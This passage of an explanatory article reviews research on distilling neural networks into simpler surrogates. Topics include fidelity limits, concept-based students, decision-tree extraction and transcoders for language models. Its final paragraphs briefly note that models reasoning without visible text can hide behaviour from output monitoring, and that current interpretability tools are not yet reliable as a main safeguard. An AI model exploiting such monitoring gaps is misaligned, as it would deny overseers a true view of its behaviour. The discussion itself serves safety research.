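More parameters alone would probably not have closed the gap. For students with two hidden layers and no convolution, each roughly threefold increase in size raised accuracy by less than the one before (4.7 points, then 2.5, then 0.9). If every further gain were half the previous one, accuracy would level off near 75%.

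Distillation did help. A network with a single hidden layer reached 70.2%, well above 64.3%, the best earlier result that Urban and colleagues knew of for such a network. Among students with 10 million parameters, the teacher's labels added 2.7 points with one convolutional layer but less than one point with four, though the students that gained most still ended up furthest from the teacher's accuracy.

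### What the accuracies imply for fidelity

Urban and colleagues report accuracy, not agreement, but the limits on agreement here are narrow enough to be useful. The table adds a linear model for comparison. *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* (2014) reports an error of 59.7% on CIFAR-10 pixels for a linear support vector machine, or 40.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Like logistic regression, this model separates classes with weighted sums, but it uses a different loss.

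| Student | Accuracy | Limits on agreement with the 93.8% teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model of the pixels | 40.3% | 34.1–46.5% |
| Best without convolution | 74.3% | 68.1–80.5% |
| Best with 1 convolutional layer | 87.7% | 81.5–93.9% |
| Best with 4 convolutional layers | 92.6% | 86.4–98.8% |

The best student without convolution agreed with its teacher on at most 80.5% of the test photographs, while the student with one convolutional layer agreed with the teacher on at least 81.5%. The convolutional layer therefore increased fidelity as well as accuracy.

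A linear surrogate would be much worse. The linear model in the table learned from true labels, so a distilled version might be somewhat more accurate. But even if distillation raised accuracy by ten percentage points, the surrogate could agree with the teacher on at most 56.5% of photographs. None of its 30,730 parameters would correspond to anything a person could name.

Linear models and fully connected networks do not use the arrangement of pixels. If someone shuffled the pixels of every photograph in the same way, both could learn just as well, although no person could recognise the pictures. A convolutional network would do much worse, because its filters rely on neighbouring pixels being related.

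### More data and larger networks

Networks without convolution can exceed the 74.3%. In *How far can we go without convolution*, Lin, Memisevic and Konda (2015) had already trained such networks without a teacher. They reached about 70% on CIFAR-10 without using the arrangement of the pixels, and 78% after adding distorted copies of the training photographs. Urban and colleagues acknowledge this result and note that they did not use distorted copies.

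Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, went much further by first training fully connected networks on about 12 million other photographs in 11,000 classes, and then continuing the training on CIFAR-10. They trained some networks on only the original photographs and others on randomly flipped, cropped and blended versions.

| Hidden blocks | Earlier training | Photographs altered? | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
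|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | None | No | 58.1% |
| 6 | None | Yes | 75.4% |
| 6 | 12 million photographs | No | 69.9% |
| 6 | 12 million photographs | Yes | 91.5% |
| 12 | 12 million photographs | Yes | 94.2% |

The largest network had 124 million parameters. Averaging its outputs over 100 random crops of each test photograph raised its accuracy to 95.5%, higher than that of the 16-network teacher. Convolution is therefore not essential for recognising small photographs, and much of the gap Urban and colleagues found comes from limited data and scale.

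Altering the photographs mattered as much as adding more. The network did worse when trained on 12 million unaltered photographs than when trained only on altered versions of CIFAR-10's 50,000. From flipped and cropped photographs, a network can learn that an object keeps its class when it moves, which convolution and pooling largely build in. Bachmann and colleagues also found that networks trained on altered photographs developed weights concentrated on small areas of the image, much like convolutional filters.

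Learning this from examples takes a lot of data and computation. An ordinary convolutional network, ResNet-18, reached 93.2% accuracy from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs alone. Bachmann and colleagues found that, to make the best use of more computation, the number of parameters should grow as the amount of computation to the power of 0.35, and the number of examples as that amount to the power of 0.65. Ten times the computation therefore calls for about 2.2 times the parameters and 4.5 times the examples. Earlier research on transformers had found that parameters and examples should grow about equally.

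The method also did less well on harder photographs. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the largest network was 43.3% accurate, or 51.5% with averaging over crops, compared with 69.7% for ResNet-18, which was given higher-resolution images. Averaging over crops helped much more than on CIFAR-10, where the object is usually already in the centre. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that fully connected networks have trouble locating the object. The alignment of MNIST digits likewise made them easy for a soft decision tree.

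These networks learned from true labels, so they are not copies of another model. With enough photographs, an analyst could probably distil a convolutional network into one of them with much better fidelity than Urban and colleagues achieved, but no study here has measured this. The copy would be useless as an explanation, because the scale that improves a simple design's accuracy also makes it too large to read. At the resolution that Bachmann and colleagues used, the first layer alone has 1,024 units with 12,288 weights each.

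### Too little capacity or poor training

A fully connected student can, in principle, do everything a convolutional one can. Convolution is a special case of a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the others repeat. For example, sliding a 2 × 2 filter with weights f₁ to f₄ across an image of two rows and three columns gives two outputs, and the equivalent fully connected layer has these weights:

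| Output | Row 1, col. 1 | Row 1, col. 2 | Row 1, col. 3 | Row 2, col. 1 | Row 2, col. 2 | Row 2, col. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | f₁ | f₂ | 0 | f₃ | f₄ | 0 |
| Right | 0 | f₁ | f₂ | 0 | f₃ | f₄ |

Lin and colleagues point out that anyone can therefore rewrite a trained convolutional network as a fully connected one with the same accuracy. This might suggest that the students without convolution failed only because training did not find the right weights.

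But the rewritten network can be very large. A layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels has 1,792 parameters when applied to a colour image. Rewritten as a fully connected layer for a CIFAR-10 photograph, it has about 201 million weights. That is over six times as many as the largest student that Urban and colleagues trained, so none of their students could contain even this one layer in that form. A more compact solution may exist, so we can't tell from their results how much of the failure was due to capacity.

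Some direct evidence suggests that training is part of the problem. Bachmann and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which d'Ascoli and others trained a convolutional network for a while, converted it into a fully connected one, and continued training. The converted network performed well if the convolutional stage had lasted long enough. This means the fully connected design could represent a good solution, and the convolutional start helped training reach it.

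### Copies with the same design as the teacher

When student and teacher have the same design, limited capacity cannot explain a student's failure to match its teacher, because the teacher's own weights would make a perfect student. Stanton and colleagues used this arrangement to look for other causes. Their near-perfect copy of a digit recogniser needed far more inputs than the 200 digits its teacher learned from. The students learned from the teacher's labels for 60,000 digits and up to about 700,000 further images of handwritten characters.

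Photographs were much harder to copy. On CIFAR-100, a student agreed with a teacher of identical design on 77.2% of test photographs. On ImageNet, agreement was 85.5%, although the accuracies were almost the same (74.8% for the teacher and 75.3% for the student). Two networks with those accuracies could agree on anywhere from 50.1% to 99.5% of photographs. The problem also occurs with text, where two networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative agreed on 86.5% of them.

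Ensembles were easier to copy than single networks. With five networks as the teacher, agreement rose to 88.4% on ImageNet and 90.8% on film reviews. Stanton and colleagues suggest that averaging several networks smooths out the small probabilities, leaving less fine detail to reproduce. Roughly doubling the student's depth raised agreement by no more than two or three points.

Stanton and colleagues examined two possible reasons why a student doesn't match its teacher. The labels may not determine the teacher's behaviour beyond the training inputs, so the student matches it on those inputs but not elsewhere. Or the optimisation may fail, so the student doesn't match the teacher even on the training inputs.

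The researchers tested the first explanation by giving the students more varied inputs. On CIFAR-100, with a teacher made of five networks, a student trained with ordinary flips and crops agreed with the teacher on 84.5% of test photographs. Blending pairs of photographs, the best alternative, raised this to 86%. Using random noise or photographs of house numbers lowered agreement. More variety therefore helped a little, but only when the inputs resembled the test photographs.

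More varied training inputs also made optimisation harder. With 50,000 synthetic photographs added, a student agreed with its teacher on 95% of its own training inputs. With random rotations, vertical flips and colour changes combined, agreement fell to 60%. Even so, students of the five-network teacher agreed with it more on test photographs when trained with this combination than with some milder alterations, which they could fit more closely.

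The strongest evidence for the second explanation comes from an experiment in which Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mix of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, training converged to a poor match with the teacher. At 37.5%, the student agreed with the teacher on nearly 100% of the training photographs. Starting from the teacher's own initial weights made no difference, with a test agreement of 77.1%.

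Stanton and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the root cause. That fits the experiment with starting weights but can't explain every case. With ordinary flips and crops, some of their larger students matched the teacher almost perfectly on the training photographs but still disagreed with it on about 15% of new ones. In those cases the optimisation had succeeded, but the labels on the training photographs hadn't determined how the teacher would behave on new ones.

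A linear surrogate avoids the optimisation problem because its loss is convex, but it can still have too few labels to show how the network behaves on new inputs.

### Agreement and performance

An imperfect copy can still be a good predictor, and two studies from 2025 examine how closely the two are linked. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, varied the number of training examples. They trained pairs of students with the teacher's design, one on true labels and the other on the teacher's soft labels. The teacher had learned from the full training set. These are the results for CIFAR-100:

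| Share of training photographs | True labels | Teacher's labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 22.2% | 9.8 points |
| 10% | 35.4% | 60.8% | 25.5 points |
| 20% | 53.2% | 69.9% | 16.7 points |
| 40% | 65.7% | 74.4% | 8.8 points |
| 100% | 74.4% | 76.5% | 2.1 points |

A distilled student trained on 40% of the photographs was as accurate as one trained on all of them with true labels. Softening the true labels by giving every wrong class the same small probability added less than one point at any size. The gain therefore depends on which wrong classes the teacher assigns higher probabilities, in line with the earlier results on soft labels.

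No student reached 100% agreement with its teacher. But the more a distilled student's agreement exceeded that of its partner trained on true labels, the greater its advantage in accuracy. Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore revise the conclusion of Stanton and colleagues, arguing that most of the benefit of distillation goes along with closer agreement, even though perfect agreement is unnecessary.

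Part of the correlation between a student's accuracy and its agreement with the teacher is arithmetic. If the teacher is about 74% accurate, a student that is 35.4% accurate can agree with it on at most 61% of photographs, and a student that is 60.8% accurate on at most 86%. Any method that made the weaker student more accurate would probably also have raised its agreement. The correlation is good evidence that accuracy and agreement improve together, but weaker evidence that copying the teacher causes the improvement.

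Language models show a different pattern. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* compares students with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on several question sets. On simple arithmetic, some small students agreed closely with a much larger teacher, up to 94.5% on one set. Yet on two of the six mathematical sets, including that one, agreement and performance were clearly negatively correlated (−0.63 and −0.37). These results are compatible with those of the earlier study, which varied the amount of data for a fixed design instead of comparing models of different sizes.

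The language-model study also used a score for shared words and phrases to check whether students reproduced the teacher's written working. On the mathematical sets, the correlation between this score and performance was between −0.25 and 0.01, so students that solved more problems did not write solutions more like the teacher's. The score measures similarity of wording, and two solutions can follow the same steps in different words, but a second measure, designed to compare meaning, gave nearly the same ranking.

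## Students that read concepts or internal features instead of raw inputs

A student that takes pixels as input has to reproduce everything the teacher's many layers compute from them, and an interpretable student is too small to do that. Analysts therefore usually compute meaningful quantities from the signal first, then distil the teacher into a linear model or a tree that uses only those quantities. For heart traces, these can be the measurements cardiologists already use. Photographs have no such standard list, so analysts use concepts, which are properties people can name, such as "striped", "wooden" or "has wheels".

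### From pixels to concept scores

The most common kind of concept detector takes as input the teacher's activations, the numbers its units output for an image. To detect stripes, an analyst runs striped and plain images through the teacher, records the activations at one layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The stripe score for a new image is v · h, where v is the vector of the classifier's weights and h is the vector of the image's activations at that layer.

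*Concept Embedding Analysis* traces this approach to a 2017 method that matched single filters with concepts. Two methods from 2018 matched each concept with a direction across many units. Most concept detectors are still linear, because a more complicated detector would itself be hard to interpret.

The student then gives each class i a logit of

s_i = Σ α_{i,k} c_{i,k}

where c_{i,k} is the score of concept k and α_{i,k} is its weight. A reader can follow this sum as easily as a linear model of age and blood pressure, provided that the scores mean what their names suggest.

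### One image classifier, step by step

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) measured how closely such students match a real network. Their teacher was ResNet-50, a convolutional network that they adapted to Caltech-101, a set of object photographs in 101 classes. The network's last layer is already linear, but it combines 2,048 unnamed activations.

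They used seven published methods to find concepts by searching the activations for recurring patterns, rather than writing a list themselves, and set each method to find five concepts per class. A person then has to name these concepts by looking at the image patches that score highest. The same methods also provided the detectors and the weights, so the student needed no further fitting.

Kumar and Ahuja then compared the student with the network on test photographs. Besides the agreement rate, they measured the gap between the two models' class probabilities, defined as half the sum of the absolute differences. A gap of 0 means the probabilities are identical, and a gap of 1 means the two models put all their probability on different classes. The last column shows how closely the two models' rankings of all the classes agree, where 1 is a perfect match.

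| Source of the concepts | Same top class | Probability gap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 0.068 |
| Network's own class directions, random weights | 97.5% | 0.862 | 0.13 |

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In MCD and HU-MCD, a concept can cover several directions instead of one. The remaining two methods in the table split the activations into additive parts. Two methods not shown in the table matched the network's top class less than 7% of the time.

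The best students almost always predict the same class as the network, but their probabilities are quite different. Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Both predict the first class, but their probabilities for it differ by 0.5. A student like this can explain which class the network predicted, but not how confident the prediction was or which class came second.

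The last row of the table shows that a high agreement rate is little evidence of a good explanation here. Kumar and Ahuja gave the network's own direction for each class a random weight, which makes the weights worthless as an explanation. The student still matched the network's top class 97.5% of the time, more often than the student built with CRAFT.

These students are not distilled in the strict sense, because their weights are not fitted to the network's outputs. A least-squares fit to the logits, using the same scores, would match or reduce their squared error on the images used for fitting. Five concepts per class may therefore allow better fidelity than the table suggests. With more concepts, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, while four other methods barely improved or got worse.

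The best method also depended on the task. For a network that detects facial attributes, such as glasses, the student built with MCD agreed with the network on 96.6% of attributes, while the student built with a sparse autoencoder agreed on 81.9%. For a network that estimates age from a photograph, the autoencoder student's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average. Kumar and Ahuja did not test whether people could understand the concepts.

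### The detector is still a network

A student that reads concepts explains only the final step, from concepts to prediction. It doesn't explain how the network gets from pixels to concepts, because a concept detector that reads the activations of ResNet-50's last hidden layer depends on every layer before it. The clusters that Boubekki and colleagues found in heart traces have the same limitation.

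Defenders can reply that a concept detector is much easier to check than a whole network. For example, people can tell whether a photograph shows stripes, but they don't know what value a given activation should have. With labelled images, an analyst can measure the detector's error rate and see where it fails.

An analyst can also study which parts of an image a detector responds to. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) does this for photographs of the retina by altering parts of the image, recording how the concept scores change, and fitting boosted trees to the changes. These surrogates generally matched a detector that outlines structures such as blood vessels more closely than they matched one that describes the image in words. This may be because an outline belongs to a definite part of the image, while a description may not. However, each surrogate covers only one image.

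Concept detectors must be checked on the right images. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) used artificial pictures whose true concepts are known. Each picture shows one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square, and belongs to one of 36 classes. They kept a trained network fixed, fitted concept detectors to its activations in several ways, and then trained a classifier on the concept scores.

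They also replaced that classifier with the correct rule, which looks up the class from the concepts. If the detectors work, the correct rule should do as well as the trained classifier. Guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

| How the detectors learned | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
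| Same kind of picture, a quarter of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The last three rows use labels from existing vision models, which analysts often use because labelling concepts by hand is expensive. In every row, the trained classifier is almost perfect, even when the concept scores are badly wrong. If the detector for "red" consistently gives red squares a low score, the classifier learns that a low score for "red" indicates a red square, and someone reading the classifier would wrongly conclude that those squares are not red.

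In the second row, the detectors were 98% accurate on the pictures they learned from but only 77% accurate on the target pictures. This drop matters in practice, because analysts often take concept examples from a general collection of images. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a check that needs no concept labels for the target images. The analyst trains a classifier to tell the two collections apart and computes

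divergence ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

where ε is that classifier's error rate. If the collections are indistinguishable, ε is 0.5 and the divergence is 0. If the classifier always succeeds, the divergence is 2. Across pairs of picture collections, this number had a correlation above 0.9 with the detectors' actual errors.

The third row shows that random mistakes in the labels do little harm, because they largely cancel out. Consistent mistakes do not. If the labelling model reports a boat in every image that contains water, a boat detector trained on its labels will respond to water.

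Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how strongly the labelling errors correlate with the network's activations. By that measure, Grounding DINO is slightly better than the other two labelling models (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), but it had by far the worst result under the correct rule. The correlation can show that errors are systematic, but it looks like a poor way to choose between labelling models. It also requires some true concept labels.

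### Scores that carry more than their names

Even a perfect match between student and teacher does not show that the concepts are right, because concept scores can carry information that has nothing to do with their names. Consider a network whose last hidden layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and whose logit is 2h₁ − h₂. An analyst chooses two arbitrary directions and labels them "striped" and "furry":

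- "striped" score: c₁ = h₁ + h₂
- "furry" score: c₂ = h₁ − h₂

The student 0.5c₁ + 1.5c₂ equals 2h₁ − h₂ for every input, so it has perfect fidelity. Its weights appear to show that fur affects the network's output three times as much as stripes. But the names are arbitrary, and the weights simply compensate for the directions the analyst chose.

Real networks have far more activations, but these often vary along few independent directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, if the activations vary along m such directions and the network's last layer is linear, m random scores are almost always enough to recover the network's output exactly. On CIFAR-100, classifiers that used named concepts were only slightly more accurate than those that used the same number of random ones.

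A more flexible student makes the problem worse. An earlier concept-scoring method used a small network with about a million parameters to convert concept scores back into activations. Kumar and Ahuja tested it with ResNet-50 and found that it matched the top class 97.6% of the time when the concepts were random, but only 9.0% of the time when they were ResNet-50's own class directions, which should give a perfect score.

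Their own linear student matched the top class only 1.3% of the time with random concepts and random weights. It could not compensate for bad concepts because it took its weights from the explanation instead of fitting them to the network. Distillation does fit the weights to the network, which improves fidelity but also lets the student compensate for bad concepts by using any information in the scores, intended or not.

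One reply is to compare every concept student with a student that uses the same number of random scores. If both have the same fidelity, the named concepts contributed nothing. Rounding each score to yes or no should also help, for the same reason that rounding probabilities made models harder to copy, though hundreds of yes-or-no scores can still hold a lot of information. Where true concept labels exist, the correct-rule test is stronger than either method.

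Concepts found in a trained network should also be compared with those found in an untrained one. An analyst who finds equally convincing concepts in both has learned little about the trained network. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several popular methods, including linear detectors and sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found that regions of a dead salmon's brain responded to photographs of people. Meloux and colleagues want explanations to come with explicit alternative hypotheses and measures of uncertainty, as in other statistical work.

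### Concepts missing from the list

The third objection is that the teacher may use something the analyst never thought to include. Suppose a teacher's logit for "zebra" is 2s + 3g, where s is +1 if the animal has stripes and −1 if not, and g is +1 if the picture has grass and −1 if not. Half of the pictures have stripes, half have grass, and 90% have both or neither.

If the analyst's list includes stripes but not grass, the best linear student is 4.4s. It has an R-squared of 0.86 and predicts the same class as the network for 90% of pictures. But most of the effect it assigns to stripes comes from grass, much as race can stand in for missing inputs in a copy of COMPAS. For a zebra in a zoo enclosure without grass, the network's logit is −1, while the student's is 4.4.

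The best test uses pictures that show one concept without the other. Only 5% of the pictures here have stripes but no grass, and the student gets every one of those wrong. If the real collection has few such pictures, the analyst may be able to make some by editing the background.

Kumar and Ahuja's seven methods search the activations for concepts, so they don't need a fixed list. The concepts they find may still be incomplete, and the probability gaps in the results suggest that much is missing. Three of the methods, including MCD and HU-MCD, can account for the whole logit only by adding a remainder that has no interpretation and cannot be shown to a user. The size of that remainder is still worth reporting because it shows how much of the output the concepts leave unexplained.

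### Extracting a tree that the network has learned

Concept methods start with properties that interest people, whereas Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, uses the form of the student to decide which internal features to look for. If a network has in effect learned a small decision tree, those features are the conditions along the tree's branches.

The network takes d yes-or-no values and gives a yes-or-no answer, and some unknown tree with s nodes gives the same answer for every input. Finding such a tree is hard for an analyst who can only query the network. For arbitrary input distributions the problem is NP-hard, meaning that probably no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time. When every combination of inputs is equally likely, the best known query-based method is faster, but its running time still grows more quickly than any fixed power of s.

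Boix-Adserà's method also looks inside the network. Each node of a tree corresponds to a combination of conditions. If the root tests x₇ and its "yes" branch tests x₂₀, then one of the next nodes corresponds to "x₇ and x₂₀" and the other to "x₇ and not x₂₀". The key assumption is that the network's activations φ(x) represent each of these combinations linearly:

w · φ(x) = 1 if all the conditions hold, and 0 otherwise

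for some weights w of limited total size. This is the same kind of linear detector that other researchers use for stripes.

The algorithm has two phases. The first searches for combinations that the network represents:

1. Start with every single condition. With 100 inputs there are 200, since each input can be yes or no.
2. For each condition, fit a linear detector to the activations, and keep the condition if the detector works well.
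3. Extend each condition that survives with one more, and test the resulting pairs in the same way. Continue up to the depth of the tree.

If only "x₇" and "not x₇" survive the first round, the second round tests 396 pairs instead of 19,800. The search never discards part of the true tree, because the network represents every combination on the tree's branches. Boix-Adserà also proves that activations of limited size cannot represent too many combinations with weights of limited size, which keeps the search manageable.

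The second phase builds the tree. For each surviving combination of conditions, the algorithm estimates the share of all inputs that meet the conditions and for which the network outputs yes, minus the share that meet them and for which it outputs no. If a possible leaf covers 25% of inputs, and the network outputs yes on 20% and no on 5%, labelling that leaf "yes" adds 0.15 to the tree's score. The scores of all the leaves add up to twice the agreement rate minus one, so the tree with the highest total has the highest fidelity. The algorithm finds this tree by solving for small subtrees and then combining them.

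When all inputs are equally likely, the total running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, the size of the tree and the other quantities involved. For other distributions, it can also double with each extra level of the tree.

### Recovering trees from trained networks

Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on five-layer networks that had learned random trees with 100 yes-or-no inputs, using five trees at each depth from 2 to 5. The networks learned from 100,000 random examples, or a million for the deepest trees. In these tests, the search kept a fixed number of the best-represented combinations in each round.

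| Depth of the tree | Combinations kept per round | Share of all combinations tested | Inputs on which the extracted tree was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11% | 100% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.3% | 87–100% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.009% | 74–88% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.15% | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0003% | 69–81% |
| 5 | 200 | 0.005% | 94–100% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.02% | 97–100% |

When it kept 1,000 combinations, the algorithm recovered four of the five deepest trees perfectly. It tested about 540,000 of 2.5 billion combinations. Such a narrow search would very likely have failed if the networks didn't represent the trees' conditions in a nearly linear form, so the central assumption seems to hold for these networks.

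Boix-Adserà generated the training data from a tree in every case, so a tree was certain to exist. The method also relies on each input meaning something on its own. Pixels could be turned into yes-or-no values, but the trees that Liu and colleagues distilled from a digit recogniser were inaccurate even with no limit on their depth, so no accurate small tree over single pixels exists. In photographs, some combinations of pixels are also far more likely than others.

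Boix-Adserà considers the general approach more important than the tree algorithm. An analyst could extract high-level features from a network's activations, then distil the network into another simple model that uses them. Concept-based students follow the same plan, except that people usually choose the features.

Some hidden functions are easy to extract without looking inside the network. If the network's answer depends on only k of its d input variables, an analyst can find two inputs that get different answers and run a binary search over the variables on which they differ, much as in the search for a classifier's boundary. With 100 variables, it takes about seven queries to locate one that matters. For k = 5, finding all five and tabulating the answers for their 32 combinations takes roughly 65 queries, whereas learning the same function from noisy examples is thought to take on the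 order of 100⁵, or ten billion, operations.

### How many examples a perfect copy needs

Boix-Adserà also proves a more general result that applies to any kind of teacher and student. Distillation is perfect if an analyst can make the student's disagreement with the teacher as small as desired without moving to a larger class of students. Let ε be the largest acceptable rate of disagreement and δ the acceptable chance of failure. Where perfect distillation is possible and the possible inputs can be listed, the number of examples needed is at most

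n = ln(1/δ) / ε

rounded up. For 1% disagreement and a 5% chance of failure, that is 300 examples, however complicated the teacher and student are.

The proof arranges the possible inputs into a series of ever larger finite sets. For each set, some student matches the teacher exactly on every member. The analyst draws n random examples, finds the first set that contains them all, and uses the student for that set. This fails only if more than a fraction ε of future inputs fall outside the set. The probability that all n examples missed such a region is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 4.9% for ε = 0.01 and n = 300.

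The result has limited use because it doesn't cover how long it takes to find the right student, and it applies only if an essentially perfect student exists. A digital photograph has a finite number of possible values, and for finite inputs, perfect distillation requires the class of students to include an exact copy of the teacher. No small decision tree over pixels is an exact copy of a good image network, so the result doesn't apply to such trees.

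If no perfect student exists, the analyst can still look for the best imperfect one, but this may take many more examples. The analyst already knows the teacher's answers and needs the examples only to learn which inputs are common, and therefore where the student's unavoidable errors will matter least.

Boix-Adserà illustrates this with 2m inputs arranged in m pairs, where every available student is wrong on exactly one member of each pair. The best student is wrong on the rarer member, but if the two are almost equally common, the analyst needs many examples to tell which is rarer. To get within ε of the best student, the analyst needs at least m/(20,000ε²) examples. With a million pairs and ε = 0.01, that is at least 500,000 examples instead of a few hundred. For some classes of student, no finite number is enough.

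### Replacement models for language models

Boix-Adserà thinks decision trees and very small circuits are almost certainly unable to copy a large language model, because large language models memorise more information than a small student can hold. One suggestion is a student with a large memory and a small, readable program that looks things up in that memory. Another is to leave the language model's lower layers as they are and distil only the higher ones.

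In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic kept the overall structure of a language model but replaced some parts with more readable ones. A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between words, and blocks of neurons, which process it. Many of these neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The researchers trained a substitute, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the neuron blocks using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

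With the transcoder in place, the replacement's most likely next word or word fragment matched the original's in about half of cases. That is far better than guessing among tens of thousands of possibilities, but much worse than how often the small clinical trees matched their teachers. Small errors in one layer also change the next layer's inputs, so errors can build up.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the original's, and keep the original's attention patterns. The outputs then match exactly. However, this correction is an unexplained remainder, like the one in the image methods, and the explanation covers only that prompt.

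nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, extends the idea to attention in GPT-2, the same small language model that Behrens and Zdeborová used. Three kinds of transcoder replace the neuron blocks, the calculation of which words attend to which, and the information that passes between them. In the transcoders for attention patterns, about 10 to 20 features are active for each word, with more in later layers. An analyst can then look for the features that together produce a particular behaviour. Replacing more of the model makes more of it readable in principle, but every additional substitute is another possible source of error.

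Some researchers doubt that a substitute is necessary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that an early image network looked muddled mostly because of flaws in its design and weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but with later improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that neurons in language models are sparse and predictable, and can be described concisely.

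If they are right, analysts can study the original network and avoid the loss of fidelity from copying it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites one of their main results, that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The post also cautions that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods would work on models whose designs are secret. The 2.9% is an average change in error, not an agreement rate. Even if every neuron had a clear description, a person would still have to work out how very many of them combine.

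Anthropic's team has since moved away from trying to explain whole models. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team mainly hoped to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking the network into readable components and describing how they interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

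Lindsey also gives a practical reason for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the outputs may miss more of what the models are doing. Tools that translate internal activity into text have been more successful than full explanations. Anthropic already uses these tools in monitoring, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
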